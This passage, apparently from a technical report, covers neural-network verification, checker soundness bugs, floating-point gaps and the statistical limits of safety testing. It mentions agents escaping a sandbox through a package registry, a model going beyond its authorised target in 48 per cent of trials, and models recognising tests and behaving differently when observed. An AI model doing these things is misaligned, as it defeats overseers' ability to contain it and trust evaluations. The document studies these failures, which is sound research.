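| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

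Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label more than 95 per cent of the test images correctly, so certified training lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points for ε = 2/255 and by almost forty for ε = 8/255. Even with this loss, the verifier can certify only about two thirds of the images at the smaller ε and a third at the larger one.

At ε = 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the normal one but has a lower certified accuracy. The lower figure may be due to the verifier's limits. If all the unsettled images were robust, certified accuracy would rise to 74.6 per cent for the wide network and 72.6 per cent for the normal one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but current tools cannot establish this within 1,000 seconds per image. A developer who selects networks by certified accuracy would choose the normal network because it is easier to verify, even though it may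 be less safe.

α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 properties. Kaulen concludes that exact verification has become a bottleneck for research on certified training. For the competition he selected 60 of the properties, including 18 that had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them and SuperSimple 11, all by finding counterexamples.

Randomised smoothing avoids some of this computation by running the network on many noisy copies of the input to get a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

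### Transformers and language models

Attention makes transformers harder to bound than ordinary ReLU networks because it multiplies uncertain values by each other. Suppose the network squares a value that lies between −1 and 1. The result lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between −1 and 1. Attention computes many products of this kind, then turns them into weights with the softmax function, which involves exponentials and a division. Many transformers also use layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

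The transformers in the VNN-COMP benchmark are much simpler than those in use. They classify CIFAR-10 images, have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and label about 60 per cent of the test images correctly. The designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training. With changes limited to 1/255 per pixel value, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and Vibecheck proved 111.

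Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers it solved only 49 problems where α,β-CROWN solved 160, so its lead on the transformers is surprising. The benchmark's designers had excluded nearly all images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. The competition results do not show whether ACT's result is a real advance or an error.

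The competition's only language benchmark, safeNLP, does not involve verifying a language model either. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark reduces this list to 30 numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies. The benchmark has two such classifiers, one that detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that detects medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with altered characters, altered words or different phrasing. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box that contains all the variants.

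α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of these problems, with a limit of 20 seconds each. A proof covers every variant inside the box, including ones that nobody wrote down, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. Conversely, a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that might not correspond to any sentence. The 662 refutations therefore don't show that 662 sentences have a harmful paraphrase.

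Researchers have tried to verify language-processing networks directly for several years. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes early tools such as POPQORN and Cert-RNN, which computed bounds for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. A later tool, DeepT, was designed for larger transformers.

Some attempts from 2026 reach the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds for transformers of this scale and for the much smaller BERT-tiny. It represents the possible values of each token by a zonotope that can also contain products of noise terms. Multiplying q by itself is then exact, as are the products inside attention in models like BERT-tiny, which don't apply layer normalisation before them. GPT-2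 does, which adds an error term. Softmax still needs an approximation.

A verifier can prove some properties without analyzing the softmax. For example, it can prove which token an attention head weights most by comparing the scores before softmax, because softmax preserves their order. But such a proof covers only one internal step for inputs near a given text, and does not establish that the model's replies meet a safety specification.

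*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model so that a solver can handle it. At GPT-2 scale, it replaces one selected mechanism with a small explicit program, then adjusts the model under constraints that keep other parts from bypassing the program. A solver then proves several properties of the resulting mechanism for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. Running the model on each prompt would be enough to check claims about its outputs on that set, but the proof also guarantees that the result withstands continuous changes to the model's internal values. The paper states that the result "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

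Duong, Le and Nguyen are working on bounds for larger models of the GPT family in a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*. The gap in size is still large. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers in VNN-COMP. Size is only part of the difficulty, since the 18 VGG16 proofs show that some claims about a network with 138 million parameters can be proved.

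A chatbot also runs its network once for every token it writes and feeds each token back in as input. A specification about a 500-token reply therefore involves 500 linked passes through the network, while one about an image classifier's output involves a single pass. None of the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that generates text.

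## How a proof of safety can fail for the deployed system

The tools in VNN-COMP prove statements about a mathematical description of a network, while the people who rely on a proof care about a program running on particular machines. Kang and Kim identify four conditions that must hold for a proof of safety to apply to the deployed system, none of which the proof itself establishes. The verifier must be sound, because an unsound one may accept something that is not a proof. The theory behind the proof must be consistent, the specification must express what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model must match the system in use.

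### A sound checker

A verifier is itself a program, so "this verifier never approves wrongly" is a safety property of that program. No number of correct approvals can prove this property, because a single wrong approval would refute it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) cites earlier studies in which Reluplex and MIPVerify, an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming, occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks.

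VNN-COMP discourages such errors through its scoring. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct answer, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. A wrong answer costs 150 points. If a tool guesses and is wrong with probability p, its expected score is

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p

so guessing pays only if p is below 1/16. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, and if no tool finds one, a false proof earns 10 points like any other. The scoring can therefore do little to show whether ACT's 200 reported proofs on the vision transformers are genuine.

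In 2026, the organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so an input may violate a specification in one program and narrowly satisfy it in another. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another submitted an input just outside the allowed region.

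Under the new rule, the input has to lie exactly within the allowed region. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the specification exactly, the tools that claimed a proof lose points. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, but the others do not lose any. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its results, so the verdict on a borderline case, though reproducible, may depend on the choice of software.

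Proof assistants such as Lean aim for a higher standard. People or AI systems write proofs in full formal detail, and a component called the kernel checks every step. In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed a series of bugs that could make Lean accept a proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows.

The 22 July release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to get bad proofs accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs whose author may be dishonest.

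According to Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists on software security, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture, which is still open, is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the disproof. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, which fixed the responsible kernel bug on 28 July, explain that nanoda did not have the same bug, but that one proof can exploit both a bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

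Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August, and its notes list three further soundness bugs, one of which affected comparator. The notes for version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, list three more, for a total of eight in a month. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last three with the company's internal models.

One of those three arose from the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal, which is sound but incomplete, meaning that it sometimes fails to recognise a true equality. It can therefore confirm that a = b and b = c but not that a = c. The kernel stored its successful comparisons in a way that filled in a = c automatically, so its answer depended on which comparisons it had already made. A crafted input used this inconsistency to derive False. Nanoda catches both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from this bug, but it accepted a bogus proof based on another of the three. A second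 checker therefore helps less when both programs share a mistake, or when an attacker can look for mistakes in each.

A fault in the software around the kernel can also make an invalid proof look valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 displayed with check marks. The security firm traced the problem to a function outside the kernel that cuts pieces out of text.

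According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, of 14 September, the three bugs from OpenAI matter only for proofs from untrusted sources, because exploiting them takes a deliberately constructed input. Mathematicians who check their own work are unlikely to produce one by accident. An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept might produce one, which weakens the reassurance that an accepted proof is valid however a model found it. As precautions, Kang and Kim mention checking each proof with an independent verifier, proving the kernel correct, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect.

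### A consistent theory

A sound checker accepts only genuine proofs in its theory, but an inconsistent theory proves everything, including false claims of safety. If the theory is consistent, the safety claims it proves are true. Suppose that a theory T proves "program P is safe" but P is in fact unsafe. Then some finite run of P is a counterexample, and T can prove the result of any such run. T would then prove both that P is safe and that it isn't, so T would be inconsistent. Besides consistency, Kang and Kim require only that T include basic arithmetic.

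By Gödel's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, so we have to assume it or trust a stronger theory. Kang and Kim still consider this a good exchange, because all proofs in T share this one assumption, whereas without proofs each new program needs its own unproved assumption of safety. Logicians have also studied assumptions of consistency for a century. In practice, this condition is the least worrying of the four, because verifiers for ReLU networks reason mainly about linear inequalities, and nobody seriously doubts that their theory is consistent.

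### A specification that says what is meant

In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to read the definitions to check that it is the statement mathematicians had in mind. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's catalogue listed the formal proofs as not having had this check.

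The gap is wider for AI safety. Suppose a developer wants a medical chatbot never to give harmful advice, and trains a classifier to label each draft reply "harmful" or "harmless". Verifiers can prove that such a classifier is robust, which in the definition that Szász and colleagues use means that it gives the same label to every input x within a distance ε of a chosen input x\*:

‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x) = label(x\*)

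This formula compares the classifier only with itself. A classifier that labels every reply "harmless" satisfies it for every x\* and every ε, so a sound verifier could approve a classifier that blocks nothing.

Requiring the correct label at x\* rules out that classifier, but texts that are close together can still need different labels. "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen" and "Take 4000 mg of ibuprofen" differ by one character, yet the first is an ordinary dose and the second exceeds the usual daily maximum. A good classifier has to label them differently, so proving that a classifier gives both the same label would prove it faulty. Conversely, a paraphrase of harmful advice may share almost no words with the original and lie far outside the region that the proof covers.

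The property the developer wants is closer to

for every request x, the reply f(x) is not harmful

To prove that a model never gives harmful advice, a verifier needs "harmful" defined by a formula or a program. If the developer uses a second trained network as the judge of harm, a proof can show that the judge never flags the model's replies, but not that the judge would flag all harmful advice, because the judge is the only definition of harm in the proof.

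Kang and Kim list definitions among the things many proofs can share. This works well in number theory, where generations of mathematicians have used the same definitions. But a chatbot's specification may be new for each product, in which case it gets much less scrutiny.

### A model that matches the deployed system

Even a proof of exactly the right statement applies to a mathematical model, which may differ from the deployed system. Before the July 2026 escape, the sandbox was tested on the assumption that agents could use the package registry only to fetch packages, but agents could also make the deployed registry send requests from its own server. Kang and Kim observe that a proof of safety for the tested model would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. Further derivation could not have exposed the error, because the proof takes the model as a definition, so someone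 had to compare the model with the actual registry.

Nearly every deployed neural network has a smaller gap of the same kind. Verifiers usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even numbers, and it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴. Double precision keeps 53 digits and has no trouble with this sum. Working from left to right,

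2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 1 in double precision

The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1, the exact answer. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may change the order between runs, so a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

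In 2020, Jia and Rinard showed that such differences could invalidate a verifier's results. They took 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs that MIPVerify had proved robust, and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched for a nearby image that the running network labelled differently, repeating the search for each of five common ways of computing the network's layers. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest of the five methods, which also makes the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

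CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds happened to leave room for rounding errors, whereas an exact verifier approves everything up to the boundary. This extra room was not a guarantee, and Jia and Rinard also found false approvals by CROWN when they could choose the network's weights.

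Szász and colleagues later separated two meanings of soundness. Let r(x) be the set of outputs that the deployed network can produce on input x, given its hardware, its precision and every order of operations that may occur. Theoretical soundness is the usual condition on approvals, applied to the exact output f(x). Practical soundness applies it to the outputs in r(x) instead:

V(f) = approve ⇒ φ(x, z) for every x in R that the computer can represent and every z in r(x)

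Many verifiers round their bounds outward so that the interval always contains the exact result. This makes them theoretically sound but not practically sound. For example, a network might compute 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision. If a verifier adds first, outward rounding puts the sum between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and subtracting 2²⁴ gives [0, 2], which contains both possible answers, 0 and 1. A verifier that subtracts first or works in double precision computes [1, 1] and misses the 0 that the deployed network may produce. Szász and colleagues prove that if the hardware may add numbers in any order, interval arithmetic in a single order can miss a possible output. They suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard, in which case practical soundness would also reduce tractability.

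They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including versions of β-CROWN on ordinary processors and on a GPU. They altered a digit classifier to make several networks, each designed to work normally in some computing environments and fail in others. The networks labelled 98 per cent of images correctly when they worked normally and 0.11 per cent when they failed. A practically sound verifier should not have approved the altered networks on any of the 100 images.

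| What changes the network's behaviour | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| A different precision from the verifier's | 0 of 10 |
| A different order of addition, easy case | 10 of 10 |
| A different order of addition, intermediate case | 4 of 10 |
| A different order of addition, hard case | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the intermediate case to luck. The failures in the hard case are less conclusive than those for precision, because none of the eight environments they tried used an order that triggered the changed behaviour. They argue that a verifier should still allow for such an order, because listing every order a complex system might use is very hard.

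One remedy is to keep the computing environment constant. Bound propagation is practically sound if the deployed network always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and the verifier follows them exactly. The proof then applies only to that configuration, and a change of hardware or software library may invalidate it.

Another option is to replace floating-point with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of some small unit. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order, as long as the total stays within range. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to practical soundness. Jia and Rinard made a similar proposal, which spaces the allowed values so widely that rounding the output removes any numerical error. The developer has to accept a coarser network, and coarse networks can still be hard to verify, as the traffic-sign classifiers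 in VNN-COMP 2026 showed.

A third approach keeps floating-point arithmetic and makes an allowance for its errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, starts from a simple test of robustness. Let m be the network's score for the chosen label minus its score for a rival label, and let L be a limit on how fast this margin can change as the input moves. If

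m > Lε

for every rival, no input within distance ε can change the label. L is usually an overestimate, so one might hope that the test leaves enough room for rounding errors.

Murray tested the effect of rounding on an existing certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of its own correctness. For three ordinary image classifiers in single precision, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary images found none at the distances for which the classifiers were designed, 0.141 to 0.3. Murray also altered the weights to amplify rounding errors. The altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33 per cent, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them wrongly. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false. Rounding therefore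 seems to be a minor risk for networks trained in good faith, but a serious one for networks from an untrusted supplier.

Murray's own method requires the margin m to exceed Lε by more than an allowance that covers the largest rounding error anywhere within distance ε. For example, if m is 0.50, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3, the margin exceeds Lε by 0.14. This passes the old test, which only requires m to exceed Lε, but it passes the new one only if the rounding allowance is less than 0.14.

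The guarantee holds for networks of fully connected layers whose nonlinear steps involve no rounding. This allows ReLU but rules out smooth functions such as the sigmoid. The guarantee also assumes that the hardware follows the standard rules for rounding each operation to the nearest value, and the method must show that no number grows too large to represent.

The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray applied it to a whole test set of 500,000 examples. It is less complete than the old test because it rejects some inputs that the old test would have certified. The loss is small for every model except the CIFAR-10 classifier, where measurements in double precision before deployment recover most of the lost certifications. GPUPoly, an earlier tool that also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five image classifiers in single precision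 because its allowance for rounding was too large. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but a separate Python program issues the certificates, and nobody has formally verified it.

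## What passing a test supports

A proof of safety can fail because the mathematical model differs from the deployed system. Testing mostly avoids this problem because the tester runs the system itself. Testing also works on systems of any size and requires no access to their weights. Any failure a test finds is real if the tester judges the output correctly. Passing a test cannot prove a safety property, but it can support an upper limit on how often the system fails.

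### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use, and that a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The probability that every test passes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If all n tests do pass, large values of p become implausible. Statisticians usually rule out every p that would make a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

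p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate p is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For example, 10,000 clean tests give a bound of 3 in 10,000. A service that answers a billion queries a day could pass all of those tests and still fail 300,000 times a day.

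When n is small, the exact formula is more accurate than the 3/n approximation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms in 20 trials of an evaluation method and gives an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the false-alarm rate, where 3/n would give 15 per cent. For other confidence levels, only the 0.05 in the formula changes. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses 0.1, for 90 per cent confidence, and finds that about 45 runs of a simulated walking robot without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5 per cent. A single failure raises the 95 per cent bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

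The 95 per cent describes the method, not the particular system tested. For any given system, the method sets the bound too low in at most 5 per cent of repeated tests. But if most of the candidate systems were bad to begin with, the bound can be too low for a much larger share of those that pass without a failure.

A reported failure rate of zero means little without the number of trials. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0 per cent. Astra's true rate could be almost 6 per cent if there were 50 independent trials, but no more than 0.06 per cent if there were 5,000. Either would be a large improvement on 48 per cent, but only the larger test would give much information about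 rare failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that, without a rounding rule, a reported 0 per cent does not establish that there were no failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's laboratory, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Compare the hypothesis that a model gives harmful output on a share p of prompts with the hypothesis that it does so on half that share. After n clean prompts, the odds on the worse hypothesis change by the factor

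[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. If p is 1 per cent, the factor is 0.07, so a reader who began with even odds would give the worse hypothesis a probability of about 7 per cent. If p is 0.1 per cent, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

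Kaur also claims that for common harms, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than one reproduced failure. At a rate of 1 per cent this comparison is misleading, because one failure in 520 prompts also favours the safer hypothesis. The less safe hypothesis predicts about five failures, and the safer one predicts between two and three.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. Life-critical software such as flight controls can be required to fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no statistical method makes such rates measurable. Comparing the answers of several separately written programs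 does not help either, because the calculation then assumes that the programs fail independently, and testing that assumption to the required precision is just as infeasible.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does the same arithmetic for single runs of a program and shows how a partial proof can reduce the burden. Suppose that a proof covers all inputs except a region that accounts for a share w of use. The tester then needs to sample only from that region, and the number of clean runs falls from 3 × 10⁹ to

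3w × 10⁹

If w is one in a thousand, three million runs are enough. This reduction in runs depends on proving something about most of the inputs, which nobody can yet do for language models.

A popular chatbot answers three billion queries within days, so its developer could in principle measure very low failure rates after release. But by then the failures would have reached users, and someone would have to judge billions of replies.

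### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the tests are drawn from the conditions of use. Srivastava gives the example of a language model tested on a collection with few toxic prompts and then used by people who write mostly in toxic language. Suppose toxic prompts make up 0.1 per cent of 10,000 tests but 20 per cent of use. Only ten tests then cover them, and even if the model passes all ten, its failure rate on toxic prompts could be as high as 26 per cent. These prompts alone could push the overall failure rate in use above 5 per cent, although the simple rule gives an upper bound of 0.03 per cent.

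Retraining a model to fix a failure found in testing causes a related problem. If the developer then runs the same tests again, they have chosen the new model partly because it passes them. The second set of results is no longer a random sample of the model's behaviour, so the developer needs new tests to restore the bound.

The tests also have to be independent. When a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each, n is 10,000 only if the runs fail independently. If each prompt either always or never leads to a failure, the repetitions add nothing and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Published counts often mix prompts, tasks and attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* cites developers' own reports in which OpenAI repeats a single task, Anthropic counts tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google allows between 5 and 30 attempts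 depending on difficulty. None of these counts can simply be used as n.

Running each prompt only once can give an unrepresentative result. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and treated the majority result as the true one. A single run agreed with the majority 92.5 per cent of the time, and three runs agreed 95 per cent. A majority is a lenient standard for safety, because a prompt that leads to harm in nine of 20 runs still counts as harmless.

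Someone or something has to decide which outputs are failures, and for large test sets this is usually another model. If the judge notices only a share s of the failures, the clean result limits the rate of noticed failures, sp, and the bound on the real rate becomes

p ≤ 3 / (sn)

The bound on the failure rate doubles if the judge misses half of all failures, and there is no bound on a kind of failure the judge never recognises, such as a subtle flaw in generated code. Kaur makes the related point that a harm rate depends on both the model and the scoring rule, so a stricter judge can raise the rate even when the model hasn't changed.

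The rule of three also does not apply to inputs that an adversary picks. An attacker looks for a bad input that random testing would almost never find, and others can copy it once it is public. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that such attacks can make catastrophic failures much more common in use than in tests. An attacker can also repeat a prompt. If a prompt has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a model's refusals on each try, the chance that at least one of a hundred tries succeeds is 63 per cent.

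Testers can respond by attacking the system themselves, which practitioners call red-teaming. Kaur's formula gives the strength of the evidence from a failed attack. Suppose a red team would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as would about 4,400 clean prompts if one prompt in a thousand would expose an unsafe model. If a team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Kaur chose these figures as illustrations, and measuring the real rates would require models already known to be unsafe in the relevant way. Even then, an attacker with a new technique might succeed where the team failed.

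### Models that recognise tests

The remaining assumption is that the system behaves the same way in tests as in actual use. Engineers can take this for granted with most machines, but language models can often distinguish tests from actual use, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use in *EvalDetectBench*, a project with members from the UK AI Security Institute. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one's origin. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

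The ratings depend partly on which model wrote the conversation. Every judge found conversations written by Claude models more like real use than those by GPT or Gemini models, and the writer's identity accounted for 11 per cent of the variation. Li and colleagues correct for part of this effect. They also measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted.

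Developers look for unprompted remarks about being tested in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the share of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In later system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate of awareness for Sonnet 5 than for earlier models, and a significant rate for Mythos 5 that is "not always verbalized". A fall in such remarks therefore does not necessarily mean that a model recognises fewer tests. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an Anthropic assessment in which the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, although further analysis suggested that it could often recognise them without saying so.

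*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often included remarks about being tested that the results would not be reliable.

More realistic tests can make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's older tests as tests 99.72 per cent of the time. With a new method that imitates real use, the figure fell to 5.12 per cent, close to the 5.38 per cent of ordinary conversations that the model mistook for tests. The model's judgements therefore provided almost no information about whether it was in one of the new tests or in real use. A model might still respond to differences between the two that its stated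 judgement does not reflect.

A model may also recognise a test without acting differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent between when they believed they were being observed and when they did not. It cites another study in which models' stated awareness had little effect on their behaviour. However, Li and colleagues point to experiments in which suppressing models' internal signals of awareness changed their behaviour on safety-relevant tasks.

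How much a gap matters depends on the claim. A gap of 1 percentage point hardly affects an estimate that a model complies with 20 per cent of harmful requests. But 10,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate that is less than a thirtieth of that gap, so even a gap too small to count in the 25-model study could make the bound worthless. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, consider behavioural safety measures inadequate against a model that deceives its testers. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

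### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A single pass or fail result does not show how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful reply. One prompt may have no chance of producing one while another has a chance of one in a thousand, yet a single run of each will probably look the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to predict failures that have not yet occurred. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can estimate this by sampling many replies or, if the behaviour is producing one specific reply, compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token of that reply.

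Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is a rough forecast of the worst prompt among n. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ approaches a straight line in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In terms of the original probabilities, this means that

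−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ

for constants C and k. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in a thousand has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, and the formula predicts that it halves again with each further factor of ten. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 would produce the behaviour one time in ten. A tester with a thousand prompts might never see a failure and still have good reason to expect one.

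Many weak prompts can add up to the same risk. If users send n prompts once each, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts at one in 100,000 each, this is 63 per cent, although no single prompt works reliably.

Jones and colleagues tested the tail method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The method used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the data had an average error of a factor of about 250.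 It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the tail method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time that some prompt would succeed more often than not. It also worked for multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, though a model may choose differently between two listed answers than it would when acting freely.

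The forecast depends on several conditions:

- The test prompts must come from the same source as the prompts in use. Jones and colleagues did not test other cases.
- Attackers must not adapt their prompts to the model.
- The ten highest scores must already lie in the part of the tail where the line is straight. A different sample of prompts can change the fit considerably.
- The trend must continue. The experiments extended it by at most three orders of magnitude, while a thousand test prompts and a billion queries a day are six apart.

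The method would fail against a hidden trigger of the kind Srivastava studies, because the elicitation probabilities of prompts without the trigger contain no sign of it. Unlike the rule of three, the forecast also has no stated chance of error, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

Later research extends the approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) predicts the worst risk among unseen paraphrases of harmful requests. It uses 30 per cent of 7,725 prompts to forecast the other 70 per cent, a much shorter extrapolation than in the earlier work. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the tail method to agents and trains them so that forecasts from a few tasks hold for many. It also discusses importance sampling, which steers the system towards failures and then corrects the estimate for that steering. This method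 can be accurate, but it causes many failures during the test, which is dangerous if an agent's actions have real effects. Other methods use a network's weights or internal values to estimate the probability of rare outputs.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can support a guarantee about infinitely many inputs if the developer changes the system. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies, and returns the most common label.

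The one-bad-input argument does not apply to g, because g's answer depends on an average over a cloud of images around x, and a single bad image has no effect on that average. If an attacker moves x slightly, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the average cannot change much.

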